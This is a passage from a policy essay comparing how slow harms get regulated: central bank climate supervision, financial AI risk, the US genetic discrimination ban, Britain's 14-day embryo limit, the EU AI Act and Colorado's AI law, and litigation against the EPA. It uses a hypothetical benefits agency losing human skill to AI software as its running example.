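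The Bank of England's figures partly support the critics on the size of the risk to banks. An extra £110 billion over 30 years is modest beside $600 billion in a single recession, even allowing for the much larger American banking system. The Bank also declined to use the results to set capital requirements. Defenders can reply that the estimates vary tenfold, which is too much to justify confidence in either direction, and that supervisors would never have discovered this without asking. Schmedders and van der Ploeg (2021) called the critics' position a counsel of despair and argued that the 2008 crisis had shown how much regulation matters.

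Cochrane also questioned the supervisors' motives. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he observed that financial regulators are allowed to act only when they think financial stability is at risk, which gives anyone who wants them to act on the climate a reason to find such a risk. He asked readers to imagine a president who couldn't get Congress to act on illegal immigration and turned to the bank regulators instead. Cochrane describes mandate translation accurately, and he regards it as a way around democracy.

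Whether the charge is fair depends on what a supervisor does after finding a risk. Carney rejected proposals to change capital rules to favour green lending, and said elected governments should choose climate policy. Some respondents to a later consultation wanted firms to assess their own effect on the climate, but the PRA said this was outside its role, according to HFW's *PRA publishes its final updated supervisory statement on managing climate related risks*. The NGFS is more exposed to the criticism because one of its stated goals is to "mobilize mainstream finance" for the move to a sustainable economy. An authority that keeps within its mandate is easier to defend, but it has to ignore the part of the harm that made most people care about the subject.

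### The American withdrawal

The Federal Reserve joined the NGFS in December 2020. In October 2023 it issued climate principles for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Two other regulators joined it: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The Fed left the network on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. It said the network's work had spread to matters outside the Fed's legal mandate (Federal Reserve, 2025). The vote was five to none, with two abstentions (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The FDIC announced its departure on 21 January (Mayer Brown, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network*, 2025), and the OCC followed in February (Banking Dive). On 16 October 2025 the three agencies also withdrew the principles.

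Bowman (2025), in *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, made the fullest case for dropping the principles. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, compared their open-ended horizon with the Fed's main stress test, which covers two years, and one of its liquidity rules, which covers 30 days. She argued that longer forecasts are too speculative to help a bank, and that its customers would eventually bear the cost of collecting the data. Waller (2025) wrote only "Good riddance" in *Statement on Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*.

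Michael Barr voted against rescinding the principles. In *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management*, Barr (2025) listed the past year's disasters, including Hurricane Helene and the California wildfires, and argued that damage to property and incomes was directly relevant to the safety of banks. He also objected that the agencies had offered "literally no evidence" for reversing themselves after two years.

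Van Der Weide, Sahni and colleagues (2025) advised in *Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, a memo by Fed staff, that special guidance on the climate was unnecessary because existing rules already required banks to manage every material risk. This official reason was awkward for supporters of the principles because supervisors had used much the same argument to bring climate risk into bank supervision. If a risk is already within their mandate, supervisors can start or stop supervising it without a new law. The lead rule was better protected because campaigners could go to court over it.

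### British and European rules in 2026

Britain has kept and expanded its expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025) took effect on 3 December 2025. Firms had six months to review how far they met the expectations and plan to close any gaps, but the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that they did not have to meet them in full by then.

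Euro area supervision now relies less on interpreting existing law to cover climate risk. The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own expectations under existing law in 2020, but the European Union has since written environmental risk into its banking legislation. Detailed guidelines from the European Banking Authority have applied to all but the smallest banks since January 2026. Legislation takes longer to obtain than guidance, but a change of leadership at the central bank can't remove it. Just Money's *A Symposium on Central Banks & the Climate Crisis* includes the argument that price stability is replacing financial stability as the ECB's main justification for acting on the climate, for example because a drought can raise food prices. If so, the ECB has used two different parts of its mandate to justify acting on the same harm.

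### AI in finance

Financial supervisors have begun to treat AI in a similar way. The FSB's 2024 report on AI identified four main weaknesses: dependence on a few technology suppliers, trading systems that all react alike, cyberattacks, and models or data that firms can't properly check. A follow-up in 2025 found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these, partly because they lacked comparable data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the financial system, described similar risks in April 2025. Supervisors know all of these dangers from earlier technology, such as the automated trading behind the flash crash of 2010.

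The Bank also has a rough indicator. In a 2024 survey published with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, 75% of the firms that responded were using AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Adoption has probably grown a good deal since, but the survey's categories are a bigger problem than its age, because the imaginary benefits agency's software would not have counted as fully autonomous even in its tenth year. A closer measure of lost human control was that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

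Regulators' existing powers did not let them directly oversee technology companies on which the financial system depends, so Parliament had to pass a law in 2023 to allow it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests.

Such a test would probably catch a supplier's failure or a wave of identical trades, but it would be much less likely to catch a loss of skill. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide which small businesses get loans, and fewer borrowers default. Over ten years, the loan officers who could judge whether to lend to a bakery by reading its accounts and visiting it leave, and the bank doesn't replace them. A supervisor looking at the bank's losses would conclude that the bank had become safer.

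British rules on operational resilience come closer to addressing the problem. They require a bank to decide how long its important services can be down without causing intolerable harm, and to show that it can stay within that limit. This resembles the rule that might make the benefits agency keep people who can decide claims by hand. But a bank could also comply by paying for a second AI system as a backup, which would protect the service without preserving anyone's ability to make the decisions themselves. And if every bank refused loans to the same kind of bakery, the baker and the town would bear the loss, which wouldn't appear in the banks' accounts, much as uninsurable households bore the cost of climate change in the stress test.

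Supervisors may lose skills in the same way. In October 2026 the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to automate more of its supervision and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. This may well make it better at spotting trouble, but if its staff stop learning to examine a firm without the software, they will struggle to notice that a bank's staff have done the same. The benefits agency has no financial supervisor, so anyone who wanted to bring its loss of skill under an existing duty would first have to find a body with such a duty.

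## Laws on genetic discrimination and embryo research passed before the harm

If no existing body has a duty that covers a slow harm, someone has to persuade a legislature to create one. Legislatures occasionally do this before the harm is widespread. The United States banned genetic discrimination in 2008, when lawyers could point to only three federal cases of it. In 1990 Britain made it a crime to grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, when nobody could keep one alive there for much more than a week. Neither law followed a disaster, and both took years to pass.

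### Thirteen years of bills in Congress

Genetic discrimination means treating people worse because their genes give them a higher risk of an illness they don't have. In December 1995 Louise Slaughter, a member of Congress from New York, introduced a bill to stop health insurers from doing this. Only about 300 genetic tests existed then, mostly for rare diseases, and critics called the bill premature. In *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, Slaughter (2013) recalls that some colleagues confused the subject with cloning and that she spent years explaining the difference.

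By mid-1998 more than 200 members of the House, close to a majority, had cosponsored the bill. But committee chairs largely control which bills get a vote, and they would not take this one up. Slaughter tried to force a vote with a petition, but it fell short of the 218 signatures needed. In 1999 she added a ban on discrimination by employers. The US Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill, arguing that existing laws were enough, that employers would face frivolous lawsuits, and that a firm might owe damages merely for filing genetic information with other medical records.

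President George W. Bush backed a ban in June 2001. After the September 11 attacks, Slaughter says, interest in the bill did not revive until 2004. This somewhat supports Sahoo's claim that crises pull attention away from prevention, although the Senate passed the bill 95 to 0 in October 2003. The Senate passed it again in 2005, 98 to 0, according to the *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Both times the bill died in House committees.

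A few committee chairs held up the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) for years, although almost nobody would vote against it in public. The Democrats took control of the House in 2007, and the bill passed there that April by 420 votes to 3. The Senate passed it a year later, again by 95 to none, and the House approved the final text by 414 to 1, as Scientific American's *Congress Passes Bill Barring Genetic Discrimination* reported. The problem and the proposal had been ready for most of the delay, and an election opened the policy window.

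### Fear as a harm in itself

*Preempting Discrimination* (Roberts, 2010) describes the three federal cases. In the first, a research laboratory in California tested employees' blood and urine for sickle cell, syphilis and pregnancy without telling them. In the second, the Burlington Northern railway secretly tested workers with wrist injuries for a genetic tendency to develop them. Each employer paid $2.2 million to settle. In the third, a manager named Terri Sergeant lost her job, and then her insurance, after she was diagnosed with a genetic lung disorder. All three cases had made some headway under older laws, which helped opponents to call the bill "a remedy in search of a problem". Researchers at Georgetown University also presented insurers with hypothetical applicants. In 7 of 92 decisions, the insurers would have refused cover, charged more or excluded some conditions because of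 a genetic test.

Supporters replied that fear of discrimination was already doing harm. In one study, a third of the women offered a test related to breast cancer declined it because of possible discrimination. In a survey of genetic counsellors, who understood the risks better than most people, 26% said they would take a test under a false name. A woman who refused a test might miss the chance to catch a cancer early, and research slowed when volunteers stayed away. Roberts points out that this argument did not depend on the fear being realistic. The fear could also explain why there were so few cases of discrimination, since people who avoided testing had no results for employers to misuse.

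GINA was therefore only partly anticipatory. In AP's *Senate passes genetic discrimination bill* (2008), Senator Olympia Snowe said Congress was acting before discrimination "has taken firm hold", but people already feared it, and surveys could measure that fear. Biotechnology firms such as Affymetrix and Genzyme supported the bill because people who fear genetic discrimination don't buy genetic tests.

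### What the law left out

GINA bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set prices, and employers from using it in decisions about hiring, firing or promotion. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Slaughter says the negotiators left these out because such policies can pay a large sum, so people who know they are at high risk have a reason to buy more.

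Suppose 1,000 people each buy $100,000 of life insurance and ten of them die within the year. Ignoring its other costs, the insurer has to charge $1,000 per policy to cover the claims. Then 20 more people, whose tests show a one-in-20 chance of dying that year, buy $500,000 of cover each. The insurer can expect one of them to die, which raises its payments from $1 million to $1.5 million, so the price of $100,000 of cover has to rise to about $1,360. Some healthy customers would then leave, and the price would rise again.

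By April 2008, major insurance groups supported the bill, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Senate Passes Genetic Information Bill* (2008). It probably helped that the bill didn't cover the kinds of insurance with the most to lose.

### How often people use it, and whether they are less afraid

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, receives few complaints under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA). The EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) reports that between 206 and 238 complaints a year included a GINA claim from 2016 to 2019, and that 440 did in 2020, or 0.65% of all complaints that year. GINA featured in two (1.8%) of the agency's 111 lawsuits in fiscal year 2024, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases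 in FY 2024*.

The low numbers could mean that the law deters employers or that few of them ever wanted to discriminate. Roberts predicted that if the problem never spread, nobody would know whether GINA had been a triumph or unnecessary. Life insurance, which GINA doesn't cover, offers a partial check. *Genetics and Personal Insurance*, a study of Canadian genetic counsellors, notes that documented refusals and higher prices involve only a few well-known inherited conditions, and that people's concern may exceed the risk. If so, GINA probably prevented less discrimination than its supporters expected, though employers may behave differently from insurers.

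The law was also meant to calm fears of genetic discrimination, but many people are still afraid. In a 2020 survey, *Primary Care Physician Experiences with Integrated Population-Scale Genetic Testing*, 60.3% of doctors worried that health insurers might discriminate against their patients, 12 years after Congress had banned it. Only 4.3% knew the law well, and 32.9% knew nothing about it. Even more doctors (91.5%) worried about life insurance, which the ban does not cover. *Black Women's Confidence in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act* surveyed 94 women at risk of inherited cancer and found average confidence of 10.67 on a scale from 5 to 15, just above the middle. Canada passed its own ban in 2017, and *Risk-Stratified Approach to Breast Cancer Screening in Canada* found little sign that public concern had changed, perhaps because the law had received so little public discussion.

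None of these studies followed the same people from before a law to after it, so they can't rule out that fear fell somewhat, though a law can't reassure people who have never heard of it.

### The Warnock committee and the fourteenth day

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. IVF joins egg and sperm outside the body, so it also gave scientists human embryos to study, and no British law regulated this research. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on it. When the committee reported in 1984, three of its 16 members opposed all research on embryos, but the majority recommended allowing it under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

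The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body's axis will be. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to regard as one individual. But the committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage settles the moral question. Other organizations had suggested different limits, such as the end of implantation in the womb, or 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form. The committee wanted a precise limit mainly to calm public anxiety.

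A slightly arbitrary limit, such as the 14-day limit on embryo research, can still work well if people can check it. A laboratory records when it fertilised an egg, and an inspector can count the days without deciding when a person begins. A rule against studying embryos "that might feel something" would be easier to defend in principle, but experts would argue over every case. Somebody who thought the right limit was 12 days or 17 could also accept 14, since the alternative might be no limit or no research.

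The limit also ruled out only work that scientists could not yet do. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor suggests it may never have been a moral constraint, only a signal to the public that some things were off limits. She means this as a criticism, but it helps explain how Parliament could agree on the rule, because it gave opponents of unlimited research a firm boundary while barely restricting scientists.

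### From attempted bans to a licensing authority

For a time, Parliament seemed more likely to ban the research. In February 1985 the MP Enoch Powell won a vote of 238 to 66 for a bill that would have allowed people to create or keep an embryo only to help a particular woman become pregnant. His opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay the bill until it ran out of time, and later attempts at a ban also failed.

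Supporters of embryo research used the delay to build their case. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, which gave Parliament a working example of the Warnock scheme. Scientists, patients and politicians founded a campaign group, Progress, and families affected by infertility and inherited disease explained what they hoped to gain from the research. When the government introduced its own bill, it let members choose between a clause banning research and one permitting it under licence. A few days before the Commons vote in April 1990, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited diseases that affect boys. Members chose licensing by 364 votes to 193.

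The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whose chair may not be a doctor or an embryo researcher. The HFEA licenses each research project, which must serve a purpose the law allows, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. Keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, or after 14 days if that comes first, can lead to ten years in prison.

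### The proposal to move the limit to 30 days

The limit began to matter in practice in 2016, when two papers reported growing embryos for almost the full 14 days. Pressure to extend it followed. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Under its proposal, each project that went beyond day 14 would have to justify its own limit, which the HFEA would enforce. The extra time would let researchers study how organs begin to form and how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. The 14-day limit remains in force unless Parliament changes the law.

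The proposed limit is justified differently from the old one. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, argues for basing the limit on when researchers most need laboratory embryos. They need them most for studying the first four or five weeks, because miscarried or aborted embryos of that age are very hard to obtain. Smajdor objects that the scientists promising medical benefits would themselves gain from the change. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London who supports the change, points to the 110 people who took part in a citizens' summit for the review.

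Whoever is right, the early law means that scientists have to make the case for permission before they start the research. Without it, worried members of the public would be asking Parliament to stop research already under way in laboratories with staff and funding.

### Conditions the two laws shared

Both laws addressed a harm that people could easily imagine. *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that ranks people by their DNA, came out while Slaughter was collecting supporters, and people had been reading about babies grown in bottles since *Brave New World* in 1932. Each of the main rules could be stated in one sentence. Both laws also had sponsors who persisted for years. Slaughter worked on hers for 13 years and in 2005 let a Republican introduce it to improve its chances. Warnock, who had joined the House of Lords, was still arguing for her committee's scheme in 1990.

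The fourth condition was an industry that needed public trust. Companies selling genetic tests were losing customers to fear, and embryo researchers faced a possible ban. Two successful laws can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. A fair test would also include early bills that failed.

Delegation to AI could meet some of these conditions. A rule that caseworkers at the benefits agency must decide one claim in fifty without the software is as easy to check as a 14-day limit. One in forty might work as well, but that wouldn't matter much. A retired caseworker could be as persistent as Slaughter. But few people dread a gradual loss of office skills, and nobody refuses to claim a benefit because of it. The software's seller therefore loses no business and has little reason to want a law that would reassure the public.

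### Whether early laws aim at the wrong thing

The usual objection to passing laws before a harm occurs is that legislators can't target a problem they haven't seen. Roberts quotes law professor Mark Hall, who said in 2001 that drafting is difficult when "you don't fully know the dimensions of the problem".

GINA partly bears this out. It protects a healthy woman with a gene for heart disease, but not one whose risk comes from something else she didn't choose, such as exposure to chemicals before birth. In one of its best-known cases, which had nothing to do with disease, a jury in 2015 awarded over $2 million to two Georgia warehouse workers whose employer had demanded their DNA to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises. The gap that worries doctors most is life insurance, which the negotiators knowingly left out to get an agreement, so better foresight would not have closed it.

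The British law had a clearer gap. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but in 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cloning, which doesn't involve fertilisation. In November 2001 a court ruled that the act did not cover cloned human embryos, and within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency ban on cloning babies. Higher courts later reversed the ruling. Scientists can now also grow embryo models, structures made from stem cells that resemble embryos to varying degrees. Because these models are not made by fertilisation, a limit counted from fertilisation can't be applied to them. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for this research.

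These mistakes could be fixed, and British regulators were better placed to notice them. The HFEA sees research plans before work begins, while the EEOC mostly waits for workers to complain, which few will do if they don't know why they lost a job. Both laws had the most trouble where they relied on a description of the technology. Anticipatory laws on AI, such as the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law, face the same risk. A rule about "autonomous" systems would not cover the benefits agency, but a rule that its staff must be able to decide claims unaided would still apply after the agency had replaced its software several times.

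## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law

The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's rules on AI in important decisions about people both became law in 2024, less than three months apart. No AI disaster prompted either law. By December 2026, neither law's main duties had taken effect. The EU had postponed its main duties to the end of 2027, and Colorado had replaced its law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

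### A proposal modelled on product-safety law

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. The Commission published a consultation paper in February 2020 and its proposal in April 2021. In Howlett's terms this was a discretionary window, because a politician chose to take up the issue. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal involving automated risk scoring, but by then the Commission had been working on its plans for more than a year.

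The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Those rules set out what a product must achieve, leave the details to technical standards and require the manufacturer to show that the product complies. To pass the Act, the EU relied mainly on its power to harmonise rules across its single market. This was a form of mandate translation, since it turned concerns about people's rights into rules about which products companies may sell.

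The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the data behind it, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it.

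Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and that they stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The imaginary benefits agency's software would count as high-risk. By its tenth year the agency would struggle to comply, because nobody on its staff was competent to judge the software's recommendations. The requirement for competent staff is probably the closest that either law comes to a duty to preserve skill. But the act contains no test of competence, and an inspector might be satisfied with a trained employee and an override button. The agency's caseworkers came to rely on the software's summary of each claim, and software that only wrote such summaries might not count as high-risk,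 since the act exempts some preparatory tasks if the system doesn't profile people.

### ChatGPT and the negotiations

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before national governments settled their position on the proposed AI Act. The Commission's draft classified systems by their purpose, which suits software that ranks job applicants but not a chatbot with many uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament responded by adding duties for the models behind such chatbots. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties in November and preferred codes of conduct. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

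ChatGPT's release caused no immediate harm, so it does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though it fits the broader definition Schiff used, which includes technical breakthroughs. The release drew attention to powerful models and away from the automated decisions that the Commission had initially focused on.

### What Colorado required of firms

Colorado's law, Senate Bill 24-205, targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, as did firms that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. These firms were also expected to run a risk-management programme, assess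 each system's impact and review it every year. They had to report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days. People who received an adverse decision could correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer "if technically feasible".

The bill's chief sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the bill to a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A similar bill in Connecticut failed, reportedly after the governor threatened a veto.

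Industry was divided over the bill. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which wanted stronger protections, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill essentially grew out of "model legislation written by an HR tech company". That company, Workday, welcomed the law but said it hadn't worked with Colorado's lawmakers. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process rushed and warned that people would appeal any decision they disliked. The Consumer Technology Association urged a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week after the signing, several trade groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that most of their concerns had not been addressed.

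Colorado's AI bill went from introduction to signature in 37 days, compared with 13 years for the US federal ban on genetic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations". He was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it.

### The EU's digital omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

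| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. But the regulation also weakened some duties. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whereas they now have to take measures to support that understanding, without having to guarantee "any specific level" of it. The law firm Cooley notes that most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

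A system of a type already on the market before the new date can stay in use without meeting the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Under the 2024 text, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the benefits agency had bought its software in 2026, that deadline would fall in the fourth year after the purchase, when caseworkers were already reading only the summaries.

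The omnibus made one part of the act stricter by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

Some critics thought the omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thought the EU had only given itself more time.

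### Colorado's postponements and replacement

In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, signed a joint letter promising to address some of the concerns about the law, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. An attempt to amend the law failed in spring 2025. Polis then put it on the agenda of a special session he had called that August, mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counts four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

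The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a deal between consumer advocates and the technology industry seemed close on Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. Legislators settled for delaying the law's start until 30 June 2026. Brianna Titone, a Democrat who withdrew her sponsorship of the bill in protest, said the big technology companies "don't want to be responsible."

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity. In a joint motion that StateScoop quotes, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law until he finished writing rules. A magistrate judge then protected firms from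 penalties until the court ruled on a forthcoming request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it 13 days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out its terms.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
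|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people about automated decisions and let them respond |
| Routine duties of firms using AI | Reasonable care, a risk programme, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Notices to the public, and records kept for three years |
| After an adverse decision | Correction of data, and human appeal if technically feasible | A plain explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and "meaningful human review" |
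| Enforcement | By the attorney general | By the attorney general, who until 2030 must allow 60 days to fix a violation where possible |

The new law does not mention algorithmic discrimination, as the news site CFO Dive points out, though people can still sue under older discrimination laws. In late November 2026, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

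The dispute has since moved to the attorney general's rules. His department published a second draft in October and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 more months. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

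### Whether obscurity made the laws easier to weaken

When a law follows a disaster, the victims notice if legislators later weaken it. Colorado's AI law had no such group, and the votes suggest that few legislators feared a backlash for weakening it. The 2024 law first passed the state Senate by 23 votes to 11 and the House by 41 to 22, while its weaker replacement passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. However, the wide margins may only mean that two years of negotiation had produced a text most people could accept.

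The EU's experience gives some support to the same idea. Its duties for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT had brought to public attention, began on schedule in August 2025. The omnibus added a ban on fake intimate images, a harm that is easy to picture, and delayed the duties on automated decisions, which few people think about. But the model duties also depended less on formal technical standards than the delayed duties did, so they might have started on time even without that public attention.

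Obscurity alone doesn't explain the weakening, since the American ban on genetic discrimination has lasted since 2008 even though few doctors know it well. Laws passed after a crisis can also be weakened. In 2018 Congress relaxed the banking rules it had passed after the financial crisis, raising the threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

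Compliance costs probably explain the difference. The genetics law barred employers and health insurers from doing something that few of them were doing. The AI laws required thousands of organisations to set up assessments, records and reviews, and gave them well over a year's notice. In that time firms could estimate their costs, but nobody had yet won a job or a loan by using the new rights. Each law's start date became a scheduled policy window for people who wanted that law changed.

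Missing standards explain the EU's delay better than public ignorance does, because a company can't easily show that it meets a requirement when the relevant standard is unfinished. They don't explain why the duty to train staff was weakened, which legislators attributed to the burden on smaller firms. Nor do they explain events in Colorado, where the 2024 law didn't depend on them.

In Colorado, cost was the main stated objection from the start. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis worried about the expense to state and local government as well as to business. A government that uses AI in its own decisions has its own reason to favor a lenient law. Crenshaw complained that the attorney general's department had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost. The lack of numbers also hurts the law's defenders. The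 Environmental Protection Agency could defend its limits on lead with a table of costs and benefits, but Colorado's consumer groups had no comparable figure for the value of a corrected loan decision.

Federal pressure came too late to explain most of this. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg links the Justice Department's intervention to a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. By then, Polis had been asking for changes for 18 months and the legislature had postponed the law once. Rodriguez himself had proposed a disclosure-based rewrite in August 2025, eight months before the lawsuit. The suit may have sped up the final deal and made the language on discrimination harder to keep. Industry pressure continued throughout, and its effect is hard to separate from that of concerns about cost because the same trade groups supplied most of the warnings about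 cost.

Obscurity therefore seems to have made the laws easy to weaken, while cost and unfinished standards gave legislators their reasons for doing so. A better test will come in the autumn of 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the EU still postpones the high-risk duties, the official explanation for the first delay will be much harder to believe.

### What the laws would do for human control

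The EU's oversight duty and Colorado's right to human review are the provisions most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because both require a person who can disagree with the software's output. Colorado kept the right to human review when it dropped much of its earlier law, and the official summary of the new law does not include the earlier limit to cases where review is technically feasible.

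A right to review would keep a few people practiced at deciding claims. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 200,000 of its two million claims a year, 3% of those claimants ask for a review, and each review takes two hours. At 1,500 working hours a year, the agency would need eight reviewers. A rule that staff decide one claim in fifty without the software would occupy about 53 people at the same pace. Eight skilled people could spot a bad pattern in the refusals, but they couldn't run the agency if the software failed. They also wouldn't see the claims that the software wrongly approved, since nobody appeals against a payment. If reviewers consult the same software before answering, the right to review preserves no skill, so it matters a good deal how Colorado's rules define "meaningful".

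Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is outside both laws. Each law mainly protects individuals from bad decisions, but people can lose a skill even as decisions improve. A bank's refusal to lend to a bakery may not be covered if the bakery is a company rather than a person. The EU act exempts military uses. Neither law limits how many jobs an employer may automate, and a government could comply with either one while its main source of tax shifted from citizens' wages to AI companies' profits.

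## Courts, agencies and standards bodies as other routes

Policy on an issue that voters ignore may still advance if somebody takes the issue to another venue, as central banks showed with climate risk. Committee chairs in Congress held up the ban on genetic discrimination for years, but a court can't ignore a properly brought claim. An agency can write a rule under an old statute that legislators passed for another purpose. A standards committee can settle what a law requires in practice without most of the public knowing that it is meeting.

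### From a petition in 1999 to the endangerment finding

The best-known American example, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), began on 20 October 1999, when 19 private organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that those pollutants may endanger public health or welfare. Congress had been thinking mainly of smog, but the Act's wording was broad enough for the groups to argue that they needed no new law.

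The EPA took almost four years to answer. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, it refused in September 2003 on the grounds that the act gave it no authority over climate change and that using such authority would be unwise anyway. Massachusetts, several other states and environmental groups challenged the refusal and lost in a federal appeals court in 2005. The Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four in April 2007.

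The justices first had to decide whether anyone had standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant helped to cause and that a ruling could reduce. Climate change harms nearly everybody, which makes it hard for any one person to meet that test. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Massachusetts met it because the state owned coastal land threatened by rising seas and, by joining the Union, had given up the power to negotiate its own climate treaties. One petitioner with standing was enough for the case to proceed. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented because he thought the injury was too speculative and the problem belonged to Congress and the president.

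The majority then held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act, and that the EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons found in the act. It didn't order limits or set a deadline. In December 2007 the agency emailed the White House a draft finding that the gases were dangerous, and officials there declined to open it. The EPA issued its "endangerment finding" in December 2009, under a new president and ten years after the petition. Limits for cars followed in 2010.

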